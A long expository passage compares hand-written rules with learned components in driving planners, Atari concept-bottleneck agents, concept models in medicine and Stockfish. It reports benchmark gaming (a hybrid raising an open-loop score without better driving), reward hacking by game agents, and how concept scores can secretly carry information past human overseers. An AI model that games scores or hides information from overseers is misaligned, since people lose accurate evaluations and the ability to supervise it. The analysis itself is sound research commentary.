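It scores planners in two ways. In an open-loop test, the simulator replays a recording and measures how closely the planner's intended path matches what the human driver did over the next eight seconds. In a closed-loop test, the planner controls the car for 15 seconds, so its actions affect the situations it faces later. The closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards progress, comfort and a safe time gap to other vehicles. A serious fault, such as causing a collision, usually reduces the score to zero.

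Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, started from the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule for following another car that was already over twenty years old. It sets the car's acceleration to

dv/dt = a(1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²)

where v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the desired gap. The engineer chooses the maximum acceleration a and the exponent δ. With a at 1 m/s² and δ at 4, a car at half its target speed on an empty road accelerates at 0.94 m/s². If the gap ahead is only half the desired one, it brakes at about 3 m/s².

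A single target speed made the car either too aggressive or too slow. Their planner, PDM-Closed, therefore considers several:

1. It finds the lanes along the route and assumes that everything else on the road will keep its present speed and direction.
2. It generates 15 candidate paths, by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane.
3. It simulates four seconds of each candidate, including the small errors the car will make in following it.
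4. It scores the results for safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort, and picks the best.
5. If even that path leads to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard.

The table gives scores on Val14, a set of 1,118 scenes. Other vehicles respond to the car in the reactive test and repeat their recorded movements in the non-reactive test.

| Planner | Type | Closed loop, reactive | Closed loop, non-reactive | Open loop |
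|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 93 | 42 |

The old car-following rule beat every learned planner at driving, and PDM-Closed beat them by 20 points. The open-loop rankings were almost the reverse. PDM-Open scored best there, even though it received only the route and the car's own recent motion, with no information about other vehicles. When it had to drive, its small errors accumulated, as errors did in the free-running simulation of the water tanks, and in one example it left the road.

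A planner that drives well can also score badly in the open-loop test, for instance by choosing a different lane from the human driver. When Dauner and colleagues cut the car-following rule's maximum acceleration to a tenth of its original value, its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, but its reactive score fell from 77 to 54.

The 2023 nuPlan challenge averaged all three scores, so Dauner and colleagues entered a hybrid in which a network corrected PDM-Closed's path only after the first two seconds. The simulator's controller uses only those two seconds, so the network improved the open-loop score without affecting the driving. The hybrid beat 24 other teams' entries. When a later version let the network correct the whole path, the reactive score fell from 92 to 58.

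The result is less decisive than it looks, because PDM-Closed chooses paths with a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's own scoring formula. The other cars in the reactive test also follow the Intelligent Driver Model. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the nuPlan benchmark, acknowledges that this may give planners based on the same model an unfair advantage. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced this traffic with more realistic vehicles, the scores of rule-based planners fell.

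### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Learned planners have since caught up, mainly through reinforcement learning. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) still described the leading planners as rule-based, but its learned planner came close to matching them. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) then trained a small network entirely by self-play, without recordings of human driving. The network drives many of the simulated vehicles at once and learns from the results.

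The best-scoring hybrid on Val14 is *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), which takes one path from PDM-Closed and another from a mostly learned planner and chooses between them at every step. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) presents RAD, an improved version of PDM-Closed, and a planner that combines RAD with a language model. The table compares these planners in the reactive test on Val14 and on InterPlan, a set of rarer situations such as crash sites, construction zones and jaywalking pedestrians.

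| Planner | Type | Val14 | InterPlan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 42 | Wu and colleagues |
| RAD | Rules | – | 72 | Ghosh and colleagues |
| CaRL | Learned | 90.6 | – | Wu and colleagues |
| TerraZero | Learned | 94.2 | 70.9 | Wu and colleagues |
| Mosaic | Hybrid | 94.2 | 54.1 | Le Large and colleagues |
| RAD-LAD | Hybrid | – | 74 | Ghosh and colleagues |

The best learned planner now leads PDM-Closed by two points on ordinary scenes and ties with the best hybrid. In rare situations it is far ahead of PDM-Closed, but not of rule-based planners in general. Wu and colleagues present TerraZero as the top planner on InterPlan, but their comparison omits RAD, which had already scored one point higher.

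A third set, Test14-hard, consists of scenes that are difficult for PDM-Closed. RAD scores 80.5 on this set, PDM-Closed scores 75.2, and the best learned planner in Ghosh and colleagues' comparison scores 70.8.

RAD's results suggest that much of the apparent disadvantage of readable planning came from an incomplete set of rules. RAD can change lanes, which PDM-Closed cannot do, and it looks for new routes at every step, while PDM-Closed chooses its possible routes only once, at the start. RAD also aims more directly at the destination and considers typical manoeuvres taken from recorded driving.

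However, someone had to notice and write each missing ability, and some additions make the rules less strict. When RAD detects that the road is blocked, it reduces the penalties for driving against traffic or leaving the permitted area, so it can weigh these violations against other goals instead of ruling them out.

Tuning the rules for one kind of driving can also make them worse at another. Wu and colleagues cite a variant of PDM-Closed whose InterPlan score rose from 42 to 63.7 when it considered 60 candidates instead of 15, while its Val14 score fell from 92.3 to 91.6.

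### Where the written rules went

The best hybrids still use hand-written checks and scoring. In Mosaic, a hand-written check first rejects either of two candidate paths if it would cause a collision within two seconds. A hand-written formula then scores any path that remains. If the check rejects both paths, the car brakes at 8 m/s².

When Le Large and colleagues removed the check, at-fault collisions rose from 16 to 40 in the 1,118 scenes. With the check in place, using both planners instead of one raised the overall score but did not reduce collisions further. Both paths failed the check in only 0.12% of time steps, so the last resort rarely interfered with ordinary driving.

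Which planner drives by default also matters. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes a hybrid that reverses the Simplex design. A rule-based planner drives normally, and a learned planner takes over when every rule-based candidate scores zero. Wu and colleagues list the hybrid's InterPlan score as 43.2, barely better than either planner alone.

TerraZero has no rule-based planner or fallback when it drives. Its written rules are used in training, where the simulator penalises collisions, driving against traffic and other violations, and the rule-based planner PDM-Closed drives some of the surrounding cars. People can read what the training rewarded, but no separate component enforces the rules when the trained planner drives. Operators can adjust the reward weights without retraining, although the effect of a new setting depends on what the network has learned.

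A readable training goal can also leave something out. NAVSIM, a later benchmark for planners that work from sensor data, simulates four seconds of each plan. *FPD-Drive* (2026) gives the current scoring formula:

score = NC · DAC · DDC · TLC × (5EP + 5TTC + 2LK + 2HC + 2EC)/16

The first four terms of the score act roughly as constraints, since a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. They cover at-fault collisions, staying on the road, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. The rest of the score is a weighted average of progress, time to collision, lane keeping and two measures of comfort. On the benchmark's ordinary scenes, *OSWAM* (2026) reports a score of 90.3 for its learned planner, the same as for the human drivers in the recordings.

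The first version of the formula gave driving direction no weight. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 pairs of similar paths. One path in each pair went the wrong way, for 8.8 metres on average. The mean scores differed by about 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Zhu and colleagues also examined planners that had been trained to raise the score. One planner's score rose from 0.863 to 0.905, but it kept to the right direction less often and its planned paths wobbled more than three times as much. Another improved in both score and direction-keeping, so optimising an incomplete formula does not always make the omitted behaviour worse. Anyone reading the formula could have seen that it left out direction, and the current version corrects this.

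### Rules that depend on learned perception

The nuPlan results leave out the hardest part of a real car's job, finding out what is on the road. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested rule-based planners with a network's imperfect perception. It replaced UniAD's planner, kept its perception unchanged, and ran the car in HUGSIM, a simulator that produces realistic camera images.

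Nine of Look's sixteen textbook planners scored higher than UniAD's own planner, and the other seven scored lower. The best searched for a drivable path around stationary obstacles and then optimised the car's movement along it. It raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 and reduced collisions with stationary cars across 80 scenes from 31 to 13. Look had not tuned the planners for the HUGSIM simulator, but they benefited because it does not penalise a car for using the oncoming lane. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenes.

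The best textbook planner brought no improvement against cars that steered towards it. UniAD's forecasts did not anticipate that these cars would turn, so the planner checked its path against incorrect predictions. The planner also left its route more often when turning, because perception often missed the road it was supposed to take.

This weakness is central to the case for end-to-end learning. A list of objects and forecasts may record a pedestrian's position and speed but not that she is looking at her phone, and a planner that receives only the list cannot recover that detail. It also cannot correct mistakes in the list, just as the Tempe planner could not recover the tracking history that the software had erased. Training the stages together can preserve information that proves useful for driving, including details that no engineer thought to name.

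Named quantities, such as the positions of objects, make it possible to test perception and planning separately. In Look's experiment, UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so Look could attribute those crashes to UniAD's planner. In 131 others, both planners hit a car, and he could not tell which part was responsible. He suggests repeating the runs with the objects' true positions, which is possible only because the planner takes positions as its input.

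Human-readable facts can also constrain a learned planner from outside. In *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model wrote down facts such as the colour of the traffic light and the free distance ahead, and written rules then rejected paths that contradicted them. This raised an end-to-end planner's score on NAVSIM's hard scenes by 2.4 points, and each intervention could be traced to a particular fact.

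The facts may not have caused the improvement. As a control, Jain and colleagues also changed the planner's path in the same scenes without consulting any facts. The fact check scored 2.0 points higher than this control, but the difference was not statistically significant. With exact facts from maps and human annotations, the advantage was 3.6 points and statistically significant. The vision-language model had missed about a third of the red lights in real images. In a stronger version of the system, a limit based on the stated free distance made almost no difference on hard scenes and reduced the score on ordinary ones from 90.2 to 88.2.

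### What companies keep readable

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a compromise between the two kinds of software. The main components exchange learned numerical codes and can all be trained together. The system also outputs objects, their attributes and a map of the road in readable form, which other software uses to check the planned path while the car drives.

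Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects both "modular spaghetti" and a single black box, and calls the separate check "non-negotiable". In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says that even the best AI models "still hallucinate".

The check tests each path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls it "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so the limits may be written by people while part of the checking is learned. A check against traffic laws also needs correct facts, and the Waymo car in Austin did not have them when it passed the school bus.

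Waymo publishes more evidence than most of its competitors. In 2025, after more than 100 million driverless miles, it reported less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers would have had. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't measure how much the readable parts contribute. Waymo (2025) has also published the criteria it uses to decide whether its software is ready for the road.

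Nvidia sells carmakers a system with two complete software stacks. One is a conventional, safety-certified perception and planning stack, and the other is an end-to-end stack that runs Alpamayo, a model that produces a path and a written explanation. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also listed a "policy and safety evaluator". If this component decides when the conventional stack should take over, as its name suggests, the design resembles Simplex.

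Nvidia claims the combination is safe and can handle unusual situations. Its product page lists safety certification and compliance with crash-avoidance standards, but no crash rates. Alpamayo's explanations are weak evidence of why it acts as it does. Jain and colleagues cite an experiment in which small changes to the camera image altered the driving, sometimes enough to cause a collision, while the stated reasons stayed the same.

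Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, published a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in 2017. The rules apply to any path a planner proposes, whether or not the planner is learned. The best-known rule sets a minimum gap to the car in front. The gap must be long enough that if the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, the car behind can react after a delay, brake less hard and still avoid hitting it.

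Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 25 metres. The rear car has the same delay and brakes as the car in the Simplex example, so it needs 50 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 25 metres. Mobileye's rule requires more because it allows for the rear car speeding up before it reacts. Other rules cover cutting in, right of way and places where a pedestrian may be hidden.

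Mobileye offers a mathematical proof for its claim that a car following these rules will never cause a crash. Like the guarantee for a Simplex backup, the proof assumes correct distances and braking rates. It covers only crashes that would be the car's fault, so a car could obey every rule and still be in a crash that another driver caused.

Tesla and the British company Wayve rely more on learning. Tesla said in its release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software that a single network, trained on millions of video clips, had replaced over 300,000 lines of written code for city streets. Wayve claims that its learned driving software can adapt to new cities without detailed maps. Either company could still use written code to check its network's output. Tesla publishes crash rates for cars under human supervision, which measure the driver and the software together, while Wayve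 has supported its claims mainly with research papers and demonstration drives.

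## Game-playing agents that must act through named concepts

Waymo's planner can use learned codes as well as readable objects. A concept bottleneck is stricter because the agent must base every action on named quantities alone. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues built such agents for nine Atari games and called them SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents).

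### From the screen to a move

The design has three steps:

1. A detector lists the objects on the screen, with the type, position, previous position, size and colour of each.
2. Written functions turn this list into relations, such as the horizontal distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A small policy chooses a move from these numbers alone.

The policy begins as a small neural network that learns by trial and error. A program then converts it into a decision tree that makes similar choices. In a skiing game, for instance, one path through the tree shows that the agent steers right because its horizontal distance to the left-hand flag exceeds 15 pixels.

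The written relations matter more for the trees than for the networks. When Delfosse and colleagues removed them, the trees did worse in six of the nine games, but the networks did noticeably worse in only one. A network can compute a distance from two positions, whereas a tree compares one number at a time with a threshold.

### The shortcut in Pong

In Pong, each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The concept agents won comfortably, but the decision tree showed that they chose moves based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues then found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

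To confirm this, they made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The change would barely have affected an agent that followed the ball, but the concept agents fell to the level of random play. So did ordinary deep agents, which are networks that choose moves directly from screen images. Scores in the normal game could not reveal the problem, because following the opponent works as well there as following the ball. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's output, had not revealed it either, because they marked the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible.

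So the bottleneck did not prevent the shortcut, and a person still had to read the tree and find it odd. But Delfosse and colleagues corrected it simply by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the agents, which could then play both versions of the game. This works because the opponent's position can reach the policy only through that list, which an ordinary network doesn't have.

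In Kangaroo, the fault was in the game's own scoring. The player controls a mother kangaroo who should climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so the agents stayed there punching them. Delfosse and colleagues added a written reward for moving up and along the route to the joey, after which the agents completed the level.

Their written rewards could go wrong too. In the skiing game, they first rewarded the agent based on its distance to the next pair of flags, and it learned to stop between the flags, so they had to add a reward for speed.

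### Scores in nine games

The table gives average scores, where higher is better. Delfosse and colleagues trained each kind of agent with three different random seeds, for 20 million frames per seed. They then tested every trained agent on four more seeds, with five games on each. In the guided version, people removed concepts they considered unimportant, and in Kangaroo and Skiing they also added the rewards described above.

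| Game | Concept agent | Guided concept agent | Deep agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 |

The unguided concept agents beat the deep agents in seven games, although in four of those (Bowling, Pong, Seaquest and Tennis) the gap was smaller than the spread of the concept agents' results. Guidance helped a lot in some games but hurt performance in Boxing. The concepts that people removed there included the boxers' previous positions and speeds, which probably mattered.

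These results do not show that concept agents match the best deep agents. All the agents in the table trained on unclipped rewards and played a version of the games that randomly repeats a quarter of the player's actions. With an older, more common setup, Delfosse and colleagues' deep agents scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo, far above anything in the table.

The concept agents also had an advantage because their object lists came from the game's memory and were almost perfect. When Delfosse and colleagues hid 5% of the objects and blurred the positions by about three pixels, only the Kangaroo scores fell noticeably. They ran this test on the networks but not on the decision trees.

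### With a detector that has to learn

In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) replaced the memory-reading program with a detector that learns without labels to find objects in images. They replaced the decision tree with if-then rules that a program extracts from the trained network. They tried four configurations of each design, and the table shows each design's best result.

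| Source of the objects | What chooses the move | Pong (maximum 21) | Boxing (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game memory | Network | 19.0 | 97.0 |
| Game memory | Rules | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Learned detector | Network | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Learned detector | Rules | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| None (screen images) | Network | 16.4 | 90.3 |

In Boxing, the detector lowered scores far more than the rules did. With true objects, the rules came within six points of the network, but the detector's mistakes lowered the network's score by 32 points. Grandien and colleagues conclude that a modular design can accumulate errors. In Pong, the best configuration's score dropped only slightly, but that result was unrepresentative, since the other three versions with a detector and rules all had negative scores, meaning that they usually lost.

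The rules were also hard to read. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that there were many, with long conditions, and that several rules for different moves could apply at once. A person who could inspect every rule would still have struggled to predict what the agent would do.

Later work suggests that the shortcut in Pong was not an isolated case. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested game-playing agents on simplified versions of the games they had trained on. The agents' performance fell sharply across several algorithms and network designs, whereas humans do not get worse when a game gets easier. *GRAIL* (2026) is about autonomous concept grounding, in which an agent learns for itself what a concept refers to. People would then not have to write functions for distance and speed, but they would have to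 check that the learned "distance" actually measures distance.

### How a concept score can hide a message

The Pong agent's shortcut relied on a quantity with an accurate name, so reading the tree was enough to find it. Reading the tree is not enough when a quantity carries more information than its name suggests, a problem called leakage. Most research on leakage concerns image classifiers.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its present form. The researchers took an ordinary network, shrank one of its layers to one number per concept, and trained those numbers to match labels supplied by people. For knee X-rays, the concepts included bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint, and the network had to grade the severity of arthritis from the concepts alone. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can correct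 the number for that concept, and the grade changes accordingly.

The numbers are usually scores between 0 and 1, which leaves room for other information. Suppose that a Pong agent has a concept called "the ball is above my paddle". When the ball probably is above the paddle, the network gives a score of 0.70 if the opponent is low and 0.71 if the opponent is high. Anyone reading either score would take it to mean "probably above". But the next part of the agent can calculate

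100 × (score − 0.70)

which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, and so recover where the opponent is. A person who had deleted the opponent from the list of concepts would wrongly believe that this information was gone.

The scores can hold far more than that. Scores from 0.50 to 0.99 all round to "yes", so even at two decimal places, one concept can carry any of 50 messages along with its answer, and two concepts can carry any of 2,500. Nobody has to design this code, because training reinforces any small difference in the scores that helps with the final task, much as it let a network absorb terms that belonged in a known equation.

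Rounding every score to yes or no would erase the message. But if a person corrects the score by hand from 0.71 to 1, the formula gives 30, a value the rest of the agent never encountered in training, so its next move is unpredictable.

### Experiments that found leakage

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can occur even when the concepts are learned separately from the final task. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images. They trained one network to score two concepts, "this is a 4" and "this is a 5", and then trained a second network to tell from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. The true answer to both concepts was always no, so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

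The scores were useful because they varied with the digit's shape, and how much a digit looks like a 4 is related to which digit it is. The first network was not trained to help tell odd numbers from even ones, but its scores helped anyway.

In another experiment, a model had to predict whether at least two of three hidden numbers were positive, but it had concepts for only the first two. If both are positive the answer is yes, and if neither is the answer is no. If only one is, the answer depends on the third number and is equally likely to be yes or no. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with ties counting half. Correct yes-or-no values for the two concepts leave a quarter of such pairs tied, which gives an AUC of 0.875. The model with continuous concept scores achieved 0.999, so information about the third number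 must have passed through the concepts for the other two.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) confirmed that rounding concept scores to yes or no helps. On artificial data whose concepts had nothing to do with the answer, continuous scores still gave high accuracy, while yes-or-no concepts lowered it to about 50%, as they should. Rounding does not fully solve the problem, though. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together describe an image better than one might expect.

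### Measuring leakage

Accuracy alone does not show whether a model has leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compared two models that classified images of coloured shapes. Both got essentially every concept and every final answer right. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the first model lost no accuracy, while the second model's accuracy was 67 percentage points below what true concepts should allow. The predicted concepts matched the true ones once rounded, so the second model must have depended on the decimals.

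They propose measuring the leak directly:

leakage = max(0, [I(score, answer) − I(true concept, answer)] / H(answer))

Here H is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much knowing the other quantity reduces it. Suppose the right answer depends only on whether the opponent is high or low, and the two are equally likely. If the ball's true position were unrelated to the opponent's, it would remove none of the uncertainty. The scores of 0.70 and 0.71 would remove all of it, so the leakage would be 1. A companion measure captures leakage between pairs of concepts, since one concept's score can also carry information about another.

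Models with yes-or-no concepts scored about zero on both measures. Models with more leakage of the first kind also tended to lose more accuracy after corrections, with a correlation of 0.72 on photographs of birds and 0.49 on images of skin lesions.

These measures need careful interpretation. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of a similar measure depended on which classifier they used to estimate it. Even a score near zero may not mean that a design uses its concepts as intended. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied Parisini and colleagues' measures to four designs, with one training run of each. The design with the least leakage scored near zero because it predicted the answer from the image and bypassed its concepts.

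### What strict concepts cost

How much accuracy a model loses by using concepts depends largely on how well they cover the task. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues' concept models used concepts that doctors already use to grade arthritis, and had slightly smaller errors than an ordinary network. Identifying 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour, was harder. The ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the birds, compared with 24.0% for a concept model whose second part learned from the true attributes and 19.9% for one trained as a whole. Some of the improvement from joint training may be leakage, because it lets a network adjust its version of the concepts to help with the task.

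Restricting a model to named concepts reduces its accuracy much more when there are fewer concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) used only 22 of the bird attributes. A model with almost no leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, compared with 73.3% for a model that also passed along 500 unlabelled numbers.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is desirable, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and few people will use a model that is wrong half the time. He trained the leaky model to give the right answer when someone fills in the true concepts, and correcting its concepts then improved its accuracy. The leaky and strict models also relied on much the same attributes. On average, they shared 4.3 of the five that mattered most for each species, about as many as two strict models trained from different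 random seeds.

This argument works for a bird guide, but an agent under constraints would lose the main advantage of the bottleneck. Removing the opponent from the concept list fixed the Pong agents because they had no other way to receive its position, and 500 unlabelled numbers would give them many other ways. Parisini and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine. If a model recommends cancer treatment from features of a local biopsy, but its scores also carry hints that the cancer has spread, a doctor cannot properly supervise the recommendation. It is safer to add the spread of the cancer as a concept, so that someone can measure it.

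### Is the trade-off a myth?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 article that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth. Her claim is strongest for data whose columns already mean something, such as age or blood pressure. On such data, she says, complicated models often do no better than simple ones once people have prepared the data well. Many different models usually fit about equally well, so a simple one is probably among them. People who can read a model also find and fix its mistakes, which makes the final system more accurate.

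The game results support much of this. When the objects were read from the game's memory, acting through concepts reduced performance little or not at all, and reading the tree led directly to a better Pong agent. Performance fell when a network had to extract the concepts from pixels, as in Boxing, or when the list of concepts was too short, as with the birds. Rudin's argument does not rule out either problem, and an agent with a camera is likely to face both.

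In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) used the kind of data that best suits Rudin's argument. They trained a small network on three medical datasets, for breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. They then evolved sets of if-then rules over 200 generations, keeping those that best reproduced the network's answers. They withheld patients with extreme values from training, in three different proportions. With three datasets, this gave nine comparisons on familiar data and nine on unfamiliar data, each averaged over ten runs.

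On familiar data, the rules were less accurate than the network in eight of the nine comparisons, by about two percentage points on average across all nine. On patients with extreme values, they were more accurate in seven of the nine, by about five points on average. The largest gain was on breast cancer, where the network's accuracy fell from 100% on familiar patients to 76% on unfamiliar ones, while the rules' accuracy fell only from 95% to 91%. On diabetes, the differences on unfamiliar data were all less than one point.

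Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that short rules capture general principles while networks also fit noise. They may be right, but an overfitted network would also be expected to drop from 100% to 76%. Their network used default training settings, and more careful training might have closed the gap. Testing on patients with extreme values is also milder than hiding the opponent in Pong, because the relation between symptoms and disease may still hold for those patients.

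The first rule sets averaged between 39 and 197 conditions, which made them no easier to read than the Boxing agent's. Kodavanti and colleagues then evolved the rules to be short as well as accurate, which reduced the averages to between 1.5 and 14 conditions. The short rules still beat the network on unseen data in seven of the nine comparisons. For breast cancer, about two conditions correctly classified 92 to 96% of patients in the training data.

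## Hand-written goals in chess engines and in LeCun's proposed architecture

The Atari agents acted on quantities that people could read, but one game's scoring rewarded the wrong behaviour. Chess engines, by contrast, have an exact goal written in code, but the judgement behind most of their moves comes from a neural network that nobody can read. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who works at New York University and at his company AMI Labs, also wants to build agents around fixed goals, but much more general ones.

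### How a network took over Stockfish's judgement

Stockfish, a free chess engine developed by volunteers, regularly wins computer chess championships. Its rules define the legal moves and the ways a game can end. Its search tries moves and replies, assuming that each side picks its best option. The search can rarely reach the end of the game, so an evaluation function scores each position where it stops. The search then works back from these scores to the best move.

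For years the evaluation was a hand-written formula. Experts wrote terms for chess concepts such as king safety, and the project tuned them by playing test games. In August 2020, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* describes, the developers added a small neural network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"). Programmers first used the method in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The network's inputs are basic facts, such as which piece stands on which square. A typical move changes few of these facts, so the program updates only part of the calculation. Even so, the engine examines only about half as many positions per second as it did with the formula.

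Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player who is d points stronger than an opponent should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points, counting a draw as half. A lead of 100 Elo therefore means scoring about 64%. The developers tested each change by playing the new version against the old one.

| Test | Games | New version's share of points | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|
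| Network against hand-written formula, 2020 | 60,000 | 63.0% | +93 |
| The same, with longer games and more processor threads | 40,000 | 62.6% | +89 |
| Engine without the formula against one that still used it occasionally, 2023 | 300,000 in three tests | 49.7% to 49.8% | −2.4 to −1.7 |

Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, was about 130 Elo stronger than its predecessor, according to Doggers in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. The Stockfish team credits the gain to both the network and tuning of the whole engine. The networks kept improving, and the old formula is about 250 Elo weaker, according to *SF wiki exploration*, a forum thread that reproduces part of the project's wiki. With that gap, the formula would score only about 19% against the network.

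To produce training data, Stockfish usually plays against itself while a program records positions along with the evaluation that a search of moderate depth gave each one, so nobody labels the positions by hand. Training adjusts the network until it produces similar evaluations without searching. A new search can then start from these better estimates. The first networks probably learned from searches that used the hand-written formula, in which case their evaluations partly reflected that formula.

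The result of the game can also serve as a target. Sobczyk (2022), in *Basic training procedure (train.py)*, describes a setting, λ, that mixes the two:

target = λ · (search evaluation) + (1 − λ) · (game result)

Suppose the search's evaluation corresponds to an expected score of 80%, but the game ended in a draw, which counts as 50%. With λ at 0.75, the target is 72.5%.

Much of this training is trial and error. According to Sobczyk, networks "for some reason" get worse if they train on positions with tactical captures, so the trainer skips positions where the best move is a capture. Networks that differ only in their random starting values vary measurably in strength. Occasionally, training produces a much weaker network with no other sign of a problem, and the developers can discover this only by playing games with it.

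The number of positions has since grown from millions to hundreds of billions. Stockfish's developers report that they rescored all of them for Stockfish 19 using a strong network from Leela, another chess engine.

The developers kept the hand-written formula for five releases after adding the network. They thought its terms might become useful inputs to the network or the search, but Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* records that this never happened. By July 2023 the engine used the formula only when one side was so far ahead in material that a fast, rough evaluation was enough. The formula made up about a quarter of the code, and the engine lost only about 2 Elo without it, so they removed it.

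They suggested that a faster, less accurate network might take over this last job. Stockfish 16.1 added one, but Stockfish 19 removed it because it had underperformed in some positions.

### What stayed written

The definition of winning in chess never changed. A king is in checkmate if an enemy piece attacks it and no legal move ends the attack. A program can work this out exactly from the rules and the positions of the pieces.

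The terms of the old formula were factual claims, like the water-tank equations. A bonus for owning both bishops implies that having both improves the chances of winning, and game results can show that this is false or that the bonus is too large. The developers could therefore replace the formula with a trained network without changing the engine's purpose, and the written rules gave them an exact way to test whether the replacement played better.

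The readable goal has limited influence on individual moves. In the middle of a game, checkmate usually lies beyond the reach of the search, so the engine chooses the move that leads to the best score from the network. A person who asks why it prefers one legal move to another gets a sequence of expected moves and a score. With the old formula, the person could also look up how much king safety contributed to that score.

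### Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known account of such changes in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, search and learning, two general methods that make use of growing computing power, had ended up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge of the subject. Building in human knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, he wrote, but in the long run it holds back progress. One of his examples was chess, where the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search.

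Stockfish's evaluation fits this account well, with some qualifications. The developers removed the old formula mainly because it took work to maintain, and it still added a little strength at the time. Human knowledge of chess also remains in the engine. The network in Stockfish 19 has new inputs that describe pairs of pawns, and the developers kept these inputs because they made the engine stronger.

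A more important limit for hybrid agents is that the lesson is only about how to reach goals. Sutton compared methods for reaching goals that nobody disputed, such as winning at chess or recognising speech. More computing power can find a better route to checkmate, but it can't determine whether checkmate should be the goal. Chess developers can also easily play hundreds of thousands of test games with undisputed results. Where the score only roughly measures what people want, more search and learning will raise the score but may not produce what they want.

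### LeCun's objective-driven design

LeCun set out his architecture in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and has presented it in many lectures since. In the version that LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, describes, an agent chooses its actions as follows:

1. Perception, a trained network, turns sensor data into a list of numbers that represents the state of the world.
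2. A planner proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A learned world model predicts the state after each action.
4. Cost modules score the predicted states.
5. The planner adjusts the actions to lower the total cost, going back to the world model each time.
6. The agent carries out the first action or first few, then plans again.
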